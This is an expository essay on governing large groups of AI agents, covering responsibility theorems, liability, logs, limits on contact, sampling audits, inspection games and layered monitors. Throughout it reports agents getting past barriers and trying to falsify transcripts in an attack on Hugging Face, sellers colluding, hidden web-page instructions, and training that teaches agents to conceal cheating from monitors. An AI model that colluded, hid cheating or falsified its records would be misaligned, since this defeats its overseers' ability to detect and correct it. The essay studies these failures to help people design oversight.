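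The saved point has to be complete, and it is easy to leave something out. In one test, copies restored from the same saved point always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases. The saved data had left out the random number generator's position, and restoring that position removed every difference. The furniture maker also cannot restart another company's agent from a saved point.

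Suppose the companies cooperated and ran the test anyway. They might find that either mentioning the cots or using a different standard finish would have prevented the harm. If investigators test one change at a time, each step looks like the whole cause. In such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) averages over the possible combinations of changes, as Alqithami does, and assigns half the responsibility to each step. This divides the cause sensibly, but it doesn't account for whether either company could have known what would happen.

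### Can responsibility always add up?

Tibebu and Shemtaga include foresight, and argue that it is sometimes impossible to divide responsibility among individuals. Their model covers people and AI agents that influence one another. It places four conditions on how they share responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member knew and did.
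- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The proof uses two of the model's measures of an agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy, so an agent with values of 0.8 and 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

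The conflict arises in feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor might review an agent's advice and enter a new diagnosis, which changes what the agent advises next. Let c be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in these loops. The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so attributability prevents anyone else from bearing responsibility for them.
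2. Each member's foresight depends on an AI agent that it can only partly predict. According to the proof, this limits each member's foresight, and therefore its share, to 1 − Λ. Together the members can bear at most c(1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1. If c(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which happens when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/c, no division of responsibility meets all the conditions.

In a loop of three, the threshold is two thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 90 per cent, and nobody can bear the remaining 10. A larger loop has a higher threshold, 0.9 for ten members, because more members can share the responsibility. Adding agents to a system therefore doesn't cause the conflict by itself, though it can create a smaller loop with a lower threshold.

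The second step has a flaw. In the paper's appendix, the probability with which a member can foresee an outcome is at most the outcome's usual frequency plus a term for what the member can learn about the agent, but the main proof leaves out the frequency. If an outcome occurs nine times in ten whatever anyone does, a member who knows nothing about the agent can still foresee it with probability 0.9, so the theorem fails for common outcomes.

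For rare outcomes, the conditions can conflict even when no AI is involved. Suppose a driver who runs a red light has a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone. Under the foreseeability condition, the driver can bear at most 2 per cent of the responsibility for a collision, and most of the rest may belong to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a valid division of responsibility always exists below their threshold, but this assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. They simulated 3,000 systems to check that the formulas agree with one another, and they acknowledge that this does not test whether the model fits real deployments.

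The paper's more useful point is that an organisation may have to give up high autonomy, the limits based on individual causation and foresight, or the demand that someone bear every part of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard systems in which orders pass in one direction as governable at any level of autonomy. The orders for the cots passed that way, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them, but the three companies could still deny fault.

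### Liability without fault

In a negligence case, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk. They don't cap responsibility at the probability of harm, so a driver who runs a red light can be liable for the whole collision even if a collision was unlikely.

In the United States and the European Union, manufacturers are generally strictly liable for defective products, which means they have to compensate people injured by those products even if they took reasonable care. The parents would need to show that the cots were defective and that the defect made their babies ill, but they would not need to find out which of the four agents had left out the important fact.

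Courts can also hold several companies jointly and severally liable for one indivisible harm. The parents could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could try to recover part of it from the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for shared accountability. They acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

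Courts can often decide who pays without solving the attribution problem. Liability gives the furniture maker a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify what the firm should change. The law also may not cover an ethical promise, such as the firm's promise not to make small suppliers dependent on it. The small mill that came to depend on the fifty timber agents had no obvious legal claim, and no single order was at fault. The furniture maker is still answerable for breaking its promise because it was the principal of all fifty agents, and it can correct the problem by limiting their combined purchases.

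Strict liability is of little use if nobody can identify the company behind an agent.

### Identifiers, logs and delegation records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed three measures that could help societies learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also warned that an agent could start other agents to do part of its work, and that no method existed for determining when it had done so. A record of who delegated each task to whom would help with this.

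| Record | What it contains | Question it answers | What it would show about the cots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's name or number and its principal | Whose agent was this? | Which company's agent chose the finish |
| Activity log | The agent's inputs, outputs and actions, with times | What did the agent know and do? | The design agent knew about the cots but did not mention them |
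| Delegation record | Who asked whom to do what, and with what permission | On whose behalf did the agent act? | The order for the finish began with the furniture maker's design agent |

Developers have since built parts of this. Chen and colleagues collected full logs without altering the agents, using a program that sits between the agents and their language model. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) gives each agent a public "card" that lists its abilities and address and can name its provider. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) uses digitally signed mandates to show that a user authorised a purchase. A mandate could prove that the furniture maker had ordered the oak, but an investigator would still need the design agent's log to learn why the order didn't mention cots.

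These records grow with the number of agents and events. A firm with 1,000 agents needs 1,000 identifiers. If the agents take a million actions a day and each log entry is two kilobytes, the log grows by two gigabytes a day. With ten times as many equally active agents, it grows by 20 gigabytes a day. The firm doesn't need a record for each of the roughly 10³⁰¹ groups its agents could form, because an investigator can reconstruct the group that mattered from its members' entries. The search can be expensive, as METR found, but it is only necessary when something has gone wrong.

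Inputs can take up far more space than actions if the firm stores them carelessly, because an agent's input at each step often repeats everything that came before. A run of 500 steps that adds 200 tokens at each step contains 100,000 tokens of new text, but saving the whole input every time means storing about 25 million. The firm can avoid most of this repetition by saving only what is new at each step.

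### Privacy, false identities and missing records

Detailed logs can reveal secrets. The furniture maker didn't want the sawmill to know about the cots, so it would be unlikely to share its design agent's log. Chan and colleagues also consider how such records could concentrate power among those who collect them.

One compromise is for each company to keep its own log and send its partners only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log. In a dispute, a court can order the company to produce the log and check it against the fingerprint. This reveals later changes but not entries that were false from the start. The agents must also be unable to alter the log, as the altered transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face showed.

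Digital signatures make identifiers hard to forge, because only someone with the right secret key can produce a valid signature. But an operator can cheat a customer, abandon that identity and easily create another. Platforms can discourage this by tying each identifier to something expensive to replace, such as a registered company or a deposit. Reputation systems also depend on lasting identities, because an operator who can switch identities can escape a bad record.

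Uneven adoption is harder to overcome, because one missing record can break the trail. If each agent independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping usable records, a chain of four agents has a complete trail about 41 per cent of the time, and a chain of ten about 11 per cent. Companies also have less reason to take part if they have more to hide.

Strict liability can help because a manufacturer that has to compensate its customers will want evidence of what its suppliers did, so that it can recover some of the compensation from them. It may therefore refuse to buy from agents that keep no records. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the computing power could help with oversight. This is practical mainly for large deployments, since a small group of agents can run on its owner's machines.

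## How much do limits on size and contact help?

Tracing a harm is slow even with good records, so a firm might prefer to govern fewer interactions. It can run fewer agents, or restrict which agents may contact one another or what each may do. Testing and review then take much less work, but agents that can no longer talk directly may still affect one another.

### Teams and hubs

Suppose a firm divides 1,000 agents into 50 teams of 20 and lets only the team leaders talk to other teams. Each team has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the 50 teams have 9,500. The leaders form another 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. The total is 10,725 permitted pairs, about 2 per cent of the 499,500 possible without the limits. At one minute per pair, a single machine could test them all in about a week rather than most of a year.

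The firm could go further and make every agent communicate only with one central agent, or hub. That leaves 999 links.

| Arrangement of 1,000 agents | Permitted pairs | Longest route between two agents | Agents cut off if the busiest agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may contact anyone | 499,500 | 1 link | None |
| 50 teams of 20 with linked leaders | 10,725 | 3 links | 19 |
| One hub | 999 | 2 links | 999 |

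Teams of 20 help less in a very large population because there are so many leaders. A million agents would have 50,000 leaders, who would form about 1.25 billion pairs. The firm can avoid this by grouping the leaders into teams of 20 with their own leaders, and repeating this at each level. The million agents then have only about 10 million permitted pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the population.

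Influence can still travel through the leaders. A timber agent might tell its leader that a sawmill has confidentially offered oak at 410. If the leader tells the other leaders that "410 is possible", the price can reach all 1,000 agents in three steps, without the warning that it was confidential. Testing each permitted pair of agents separately could miss this, because no single pair carries the price all the way.

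Leaders and hubs can also become bottlenecks. If 999 agents each ask the hub one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the hub receives more than eight hours of work every hour. A team leader answering 19 members at the same rate would need less than ten minutes an hour. A hub is a single point of failure, since one mistaken instruction from it can misdirect everyone. But a hub also makes monitoring easier, because a monitor that reads its messages sees all the permitted traffic.

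These counts leave out shared channels. In Zhang and colleagues' Fermat run, for example, any two helpers could affect each other through the database. Forbidding a link also works only if agents can't get past the barrier, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past theirs.

### Do leaders and roles help?

Anthropic tested larger teams by asking them to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Between 10 and 80 agents worked for 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, with a shared forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic repeated the experiment with five models. It also tried three versions of the instructions. The first told the agents only to form teams and work together. The second specified the types of team, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

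As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the finished code. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but their agents avoided conflicts largely by working on separate files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

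Assigning roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. But every agent could still use the forum and change the shared code, so the experiment didn't test enforced limits on contact. It shows only that telling agents about a hierarchy may not be enough.

A leader did help in a different experiment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent and made the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different jobs, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every size, though less in the largest teams.

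The lead probably helped because the task had a clear measure of success, so it could rank jobs by value and decide which mattered most. A chief executive agent has no comparable way to rank ideas for a fantasy game. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents competed to have code changes accepted before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if each knew the priority order, so a written rule can sometimes replace a channel of communication.

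Cutting off communication had mixed effects. In the budget experiment, Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't. In a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases with messages and 81 per cent without. The clinic's agents still shared a calendar and patient notes, so they could see much of what they needed without asking. A firm that bans messages but keeps such records may lose little performance, but it has to monitor the records because agents can communicate through them.

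The most drastic limit is to replace the team with one agent that serves everyone. In all four of the study's settings, the single agent did better than ordinary teams, though some teams did better than it once they had a lead agent or better instructions. A furniture maker with a few purchasing agents could consider replacing them with one, but it could not share that agent with a sawmill, because the two companies want different prices.

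Limited contact can also improve a team's thinking. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong et al., 2026) found that agents collaborating on hard mathematics tend to settle too early on the same idea. On 23 research-level problems, independent agents solved 35 per cent and a team of four solved 57 per cent. A system that first explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78 per cent. The paper also compared the same ten agents organised as one group and as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and it scored up to 13 points higher.

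### Limits on what agents may do

A rate limit caps how often an agent may take an action. It stops floods like the one in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where a limit could have held each program to one request a minute instead of 1,800. Rate limits also leave more time to correct mistakes. If a timber agent may email only one supplier every six minutes, it needs almost four hours to send a leaked price to forty sawmills. But fifty agents with that limit could email fifty suppliers at once, so the firm also needs a limit on the group's total.

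A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measurement passes a threshold. It is meant for failures that develop faster than people can react. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices based on each other's. In April 2011, the price of a biology book reached $23,698,655.93. Suppose one program charges 25 per cent more than its rival, and the rival charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round raises both prices by about 24 per cent, so a $100 book costs more than $20 million after 58 rounds. A circuit breaker set at twice the starting price would stop the sellers in the fourth round.

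The breaker trips only if the danger shows up in something it measures. One leaked price in an ordinary email would not trigger it, and neither would a small mill slowly becoming dependent if nobody tracked the mill's share of orders. A low threshold catches more problems but also interrupts more honest work.

Narrow permissions stop an agent from doing harm with access it didn't need. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) warns against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted external communication. A web page could contain hidden instructions to send the private data to a stranger, and the agent would be able to obey. If the agent that reads the web can't see private files, it can't follow those instructions.

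Spera's proof about safe agents and unsafe groups implies that splitting the access among several agents is not enough if they can pool it again. The web-reading agent might pass the hidden instructions to the agent that holds the files. Hyland and colleagues therefore also want to specify what agents may pass to one another. The furniture maker could let its web-reading agent send only a price, a quantity and a date to the agent that holds its contracts, so that it could not pass on instructions.

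Permissions also have to take effect before an irreversible action runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes between blocking an action before it runs and letting it run but withholding the result from the agent. Only blocking can prevent the action. If an agent has already emailed a confidential price, hiding the delivery receipt from the agent doesn't undo the disclosure.

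Hyland and colleagues also propose building agents that can do only one kind of task. An agent that can compare timber prices but can't write software would be of little use to a group planning a cyberattack. They concede that such systems have less general ability for the same computing power. They warn that a coordinating agent with unrestricted access to all the information and tools would recreate the single powerful system that the design is meant to avoid. Their remedies include using several coordinators that have narrow duties and check one another.

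This is an argument about design, and Hyland and colleagues don't test it. There is also evidence of a drawback. When Shen and colleagues' consulting teams divided their work into narrow pieces, ethical limits tended to disappear. Narrow permissions need not cause this, because an agent can know the purpose of a job without being allowed to do all of it. But the furniture maker would have to tell its agents more about the job than their own tasks require.

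### Certifying a fixed team

A firm that keeps a team small and unchanging can measure how reliable the whole team is. Engineers often estimate this by multiplying the members' success rates, which assumes that their errors are independent. If four agents each follow their instructions on 90 per cent of jobs, the estimate for the team is about 66 per cent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial jobs, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small model, 90 per cent of the jobs that either failed were failed by both. Some of this overlap may have come from the second agent working from the first one's output. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap significantly, so the shared model was at least part of the cause.

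Overlap in errors matters most when one agent is supposed to make up for another's failures. Suppose each of two agents fails on 39 per cent of jobs, about the rate in these experiments. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 15 per cent of jobs. With the measured overlap, both fail on about 37 per cent, so the second agent adds almost no protection.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate is a guaranteed minimum for how often all the agents in a team keep to their instructions. It holds however the agents' errors are related. To calculate it, the firm measures how often each agent succeeds and how often both agents in each pair succeed on the same job. It then finds the lowest success rate for the whole team that fits those measurements.

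For example, suppose three agents each succeed on 60 per cent of jobs, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent. The first agent's 60 per cent includes the 46.5 per cent it shares with the second agent and the 46.5 per cent it shares with the third. These two shares must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points, so all three agents succeed together on at least 33 per cent of jobs. Without the measurements for pairs, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

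The real method also accounts for chance variation in a limited number of test jobs, and it improves with more detailed measurements. In a test with four agents, adding measurements for groups of three raised the guaranteed minimum from 25 to 41 per cent. That is too low for most businesses, but it is more reliable than a higher figure based on a false assumption.

A certificate is valid only while the mix of jobs, the model versions and the arrangement of agents stay the same. If the furniture maker updates one agent's model or adds a fifth agent, it needs a new certificate. The calculation also has to consider every combination of successes and failures, of which there are 16 for four agents but more than a million for twenty. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about eight agents. A larger system would have to be certified in parts, and combining the results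 gives a weaker guarantee.

The certificate covers only instructions the firm has written and can check, so it would not rule out a group-level failure such as the small sawmill's dependence on the furniture maker.

### Should large swarms be illegal?

Davenport (2026) argues in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large groups of agents, often called swarms. He co-wrote an early book on AI agents and does not oppose them in general, but he thinks they need human oversight, which he believes is possible only for "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites the attack on Hugging Face and several other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and doubts that agents can be trusted to monitor one another. Wright (2026) reports in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that others have also called for stricter regulation of swarms, though that need not mean a ban.

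Davenport's case for a cap is stronger than he claims, because the number of possible groups grows so quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents can form only 1,013 groups of two or more, so a firm could test them all in 17 hours at a minute per group. No firm could test all the groups that even 100 agents can form. A cap would also protect people from harms that nobody has thought of, which norms and circuit breakers can't do reliably. And a government could raise the cap later if monitoring improved, but it couldn't undo a serious attack.

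Davenport offers no measurements to support the figure of ten, and the work of oversight depends on what agents do as well as how many there are. If ten agents each take 1,000 actions a day, approving every action at ten seconds apiece takes about 28 hours, which is too much for one person. A hundred agents that each take ten actions a day would need less than three hours. Small groups can also cause harm. Anthropic's sellers colluded in groups of three to eight, and in another case three agents fought over one program.

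A cap on the number of agents would also delay useful work. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Ten agents would need about ten years to put in the same number of hours, and about four months to match the 1,000-agent Fermat proof. Contact among agents can be useful too. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and share their findings on a forum, and these agents found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas the separate agents had searched. Inside the areas the separate agents had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

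These delays may be overestimates. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly. If much of the 10,000 agents' effort was redundant, a smaller team would have needed far less than ten years. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and nobody has published a test of a team of ten on the same problem.

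A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one agent. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport describes how a program can divide a step into smaller ones and send each to a separate loop of requests to a language model. He thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better name for this than "agent swarm". One company might count such a program as a single agent and another as fifty. A company could also stay under a cap of ten agents by giving each one a hundred jobs in turn, and its conduct would be no easier to oversee.

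The attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. OpenAI had launched its agents to work separately, so they did not officially count as a team, and a cap on team size would not have applied. A cap on all the agents a company runs at once would have applied, but it would also have restricted the many unconnected copies that serve individual customers. A regulator could distinguish the two cases only by knowing which agents were in contact, and OpenAI didn't know that about its own agents.

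## Can rules be enforced by checking only some interactions?

A firm can check a random sample of what its agents do instead of reducing their number or the contact between them. Sampling works well against small breaches that agents repeat many times, but badly against a single disastrous one.

### What a random sample catches

If a monitor checks each interaction independently with probability q and recognises every breach it checks, it misses any one breach with probability 1 − q and all of k breaches with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

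| Number of breaches | 1% of interactions checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The monitor would have to check 95 per cent of all interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single breach. The economist George Stigler used the same formula in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) to argue that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums.

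Catching one breach out of 300 is enough if all 300 have the same cause. If a badly worded instruction makes every timber agent leak prices, the firm can rewrite it for all of them after finding one leak. If the breaches have 300 separate causes, a firm that checks 1 per cent of interactions will find about three of the causes and leave the rest uncorrected.

The number of checks needed to estimate how often agents breach a norm doesn't have to grow with the number of interactions. If the firm checks 10,000 interactions at random and finds no breach, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 are breaches, whether its agents had a million interactions or a hundred million. But at that rate there could still be up to about 300 breaches in a million interactions, and 30,000 in a hundred million.

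Sampling single messages rarely catches harms that arise from a combination of messages. In the earlier example, the agents could identify a sawmill worker only by combining three facts held in three places. If each fact appears in one message, a 1 per cent sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three. The firm would do better to sample whole jobs and read everything the agents wrote about each. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends audits like this, which reconstruct the full history of an interaction. It also suggests replaying an episode with some communication removed to see whether the agents still coordinate.

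### How large must the penalty be?

Checking a sample can also prevent breaches that it would not have caught, if the risk of a penalty discourages them. The standard account is Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. A penalty deters someone indifferent to risk if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, deterring a breach worth 100 takes a penalty above 10,000, or above 9,900 if the offender also has to give back the gain.

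Penalties are usually cheaper than inspections, which favours checking very little and punishing very harshly. Becker shows that this would minimise the cost to society if offenders were indifferent to risk and the penalty were a fine. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) likewise finds that the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect behaviour only through their product, but adds that different combinations of the two are not equally good for welfare.

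Checking fewer actions and raising the fine to compensate makes each false alarm more harmful. Suppose traders on a marketplace take a million acceptable actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of those it checks. If it checks 1 per cent of actions and the fine is 10,000, ten innocent traders a day pay 10,000 each. If it checks 10 per cent and the fine is 1,000, a hundred pay 1,000 each. The total is the same, but the larger fine could ruin a small firm that did nothing wrong.

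Penalties also need to rise with the harm. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a marketplace expels traders for any breach, a trader who has leaked one price has no reason to stop.

### When agents adapt to the audit rate

Becker's condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but if breaches become rare, an auditor finds little and may save money by checking less, which makes breaches worthwhile again. Economists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who has an incentive to break the rules. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among their uses. In the simplest version, the other side obeys if the inspector always checks, so the checks are wasted, and breaks the rules if the inspector never checks.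 The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, with particular probabilities.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to one AI model that does a task and another that audits it. Suppose the first model gains 100 from a breach and loses 10,000 if caught, while the auditor loses 1 on each audit and gains 50 for each breach it catches. The first model is indifferent between obeying and breaching when the audit rate is 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when 1/50, or 2 per cent, of interactions are breaches. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 0.5 per cent but leaves breaches at 2 per cent. To reduce breaches, the firm has to reduce the auditor's loss on each audit or reward it more for catching them.

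Models that learn gradually may never settle at these rates, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. One copy of a small model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another checked the programs for errors. A controller tried eight sets of rewards and favoured those that had worked best recently. The first copy's rate of submitting wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of tasks, but stayed near 60 per cent under fixed rewards. On a separate set of programming tasks, the model trained with adjusted rewards made fewer errors than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks. Each method had only one training run.

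An inspector can escape the cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In von Stengel's model, if the inspected party knows that the inspector will follow a random schedule, it obeys as long as inspections remain. The furniture maker could program a rate slightly above the minimum into its software and prevent managers from lowering it after a quiet month. It could safely announce the rate if nobody can predict which interactions it will check.

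Agents that can count inspections will know when an inspector has none left. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for ten days, and the penalty for a breach equals the gain from it. Von Stengel's formula gives a probability of 1/11 for inspecting on the first day, rising to 1/3 if the inspection is still unused with two days left. Once the inspector has used it, nothing deters a breach for the rest of the period. A monitor that decides at random whether to check each interaction, independently of its earlier choices, avoids this problem.

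### Whom does the penalty deter?

A penalty deters only someone who can foresee it and act differently. On a marketplace, that is usually the operator, the company that runs the agent. The operator can change the agent's instructions, restrict its permissions or replace it.

Limited liability weakens this incentive, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If an operator has assets of 2,000 and faces a 1 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is at most 20, so it profits on average from any breach worth more than 20. To raise the expected loss, the marketplace could check 5 per cent of interactions or require a deposit of 10,000 before the operator may trade. Without a deposit, an operator could limit its losses by putting each agent in a separate company with almost no assets.

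The furniture maker gains nothing by fining its own agents, since it would be paying itself. Under singular governance, sampling interactions mainly helps a firm find and correct faults.

The agents themselves may not respond to penalties. A language model usually doesn't learn from each job it does, so a penalty after the job won't change its later behavior unless someone retrains the model or puts a record of the penalty where the model will read it. A warning before the job can affect what an agent does, but not always as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly expected an audit of their transcripts, and some of them tested ways to falsify the record.

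In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested random audits on two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposed deals, each with up to four checkable claims, such as that its risk was within the limit. A risk manager audited some proposals, sometimes checking only a few of the claims. The risk manager rarely approved a bad deal, whatever the audit rate, the number of claims checked or the trader's incentive to lie. This is encouraging for anyone who can do only spot checks, but deterrence may not be the reason, since the audit rate made little difference. The risk manager also rejected most borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, which alone could have kept bad approvals low.

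Agents that do learn from penalties can learn to hide their cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that loses its reward whenever a monitor detects cheating during training. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating but only 40 per cent of concealed cheating. Open cheating then earns the reward one time in ten and concealed cheating six times in ten, so training favours concealment unless hiding reduces the reward enough to offset this advantage. The number of alerts falls, and the developer may believe the cheating has stopped.

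A larger penalty is a poor remedy. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The right amount also depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which can't be determined from its alerts. Hochberg finds it more effective to remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flaw that makes it possible, or to reward agents for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. These results come from a mathematical model, but they give a company good reason not to train its agents on the same checks it uses to judge them.

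### Checking the riskiest interactions more often

A firm can improve on a uniform sample by checking interactions more often when a breach would do more harm or bring the agent a larger gain. If the penalty is fixed at 10,000, deterring a breach that gains the agent 100 requires an audit rate just above 1 per cent, while deterring one that gains it 5,000 requires a rate above 50 per cent.

Suppose the furniture maker can afford 10,000 careful checks for a million actions a day:

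| Type of action | Number a day | Checks in a uniform sample | Checks weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a contract | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Emailing a supplier | 9,000 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Routine work | 990,000 | 9,900 | 4,500 |

With no increase in the total number of checks, the chance of examining a single bad contract rises from 1 to 100 per cent, while the chance of examining a given routine action falls from 1 to about 0.45 per cent.

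Checking risky actions more often gives agents a reason to make a dangerous action look routine. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies this problem with a model in which agents see how often the auditor checks each type of agent and can then misreport their own type. The auditor sets those rates on the assumption that the agents will respond in the way that is worst for it. The furniture maker should classify actions from its payment and email records rather than from the agents' descriptions, and should keep the audit rate above zero in every category.

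Layered review applies a quick check to every action and a more demanding check to the actions that the first one selects. A small model can read every action once with modest compute, so the firm mainly needs to ration human attention and checks that require long records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used simple rules for the first check. Some rules looked at a single action, and others looked for a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something outside. If a rule matched, a language model examined the action and the steps before it, and could block the action before it ran.

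In a test on 149 recorded runs, the layered system used 69 per cent fewer tokens than having the language model examine every action. It detected 72.8 per cent of the harmful runs, compared with 81.5 per cent when the model examined every action. It also wrongly flagged fewer of the safe runs, 5.9 per cent compared with 11.8 per cent. Its false alarm rate may not be dependable, because it flagged 24.2 per cent of safe runs in an earlier validation set.

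Full review caught ten harmful runs that the layered system missed. In five of them, the rules did not flag the crucial action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded by number, without the button's text, so no rule could have identified them. In the other five runs, the language model examined the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

To estimate how many breaches its first layer of checks misses, a firm has to carefully check a random sample of the actions that layer passes. If the layer passes 990,000 actions, and careful checks on a random 1 per cent of them find three breaches, about 300 breaches probably got through, though this estimate is rough.

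### Indicators for the whole population

Even if the firm carefully checked each order on its own, it would approve all fifty orders that made the small sawmill dependent on the furniture maker. To detect this kind of harm, the firm needs a population-level indicator, a number that measures the agents' combined behavior.

Concentration is one such indicator. If the furniture maker tracks its share of each mill's output and sets a warning at 30 per cent, the fifteenth order of 2 per cent triggers it. Another is a sudden similarity in behaviour, which could reveal sellers matching prices or many copies making the same mistake. The agents could also be reacting sensibly to the same news, so similarity is a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. A third is growth in contact, which can reveal a new channel, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. Counting how many agents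 connected to each internal address might have revealed the board before anyone read a message.

The firm can compute most indicators in one pass through the records. Measuring similarity can take more computation if the firm compares every pair of agents, which is manageable for a thousand agents but not for a million. It is harder to know which changes should cause alarm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, a call for research proposals, treats it as an open question which conditions make a population of agents unstable and which network structures make it fragile.

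### A test with up to 500 simulated agents

In a December 2025 study, Alqithami built the method for dividing blame described earlier into a larger system that monitors indicators and intervenes when they drift. The proposed indicators include the inequality of agents' rewards, the similarity of their actions and the load on a shared resource. For each one, a detector adds up how far the readings exceed their normal level plus a small allowance. If the normal level is 0.20, the allowance is 0.02 and the readings rise to 0.25, the total grows by 0.03 at each step. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, so a small but lasting change can trigger it.

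After an alarm, the system identifies the agents most responsible and reduces their rewards. If an agent keeps causing alarms, the system patches it with a small program that blocks the forbidden action.

Alqithami tested this on two simple games. In one, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and taking too much was a violation. In the other, they paid into a common fund, and paying too little was a violation. The main experiment included 87,480 runs with 10, 50 or 100 agents, and varied the penalties, the agents' information and the share of hostile agents. The system reduced violations in 96 per cent of the conditions, with a median reduction of 11.9 per cent, and had almost no effect on the agents' total welfare. When some agents turned hostile, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps in a run of 2,000.

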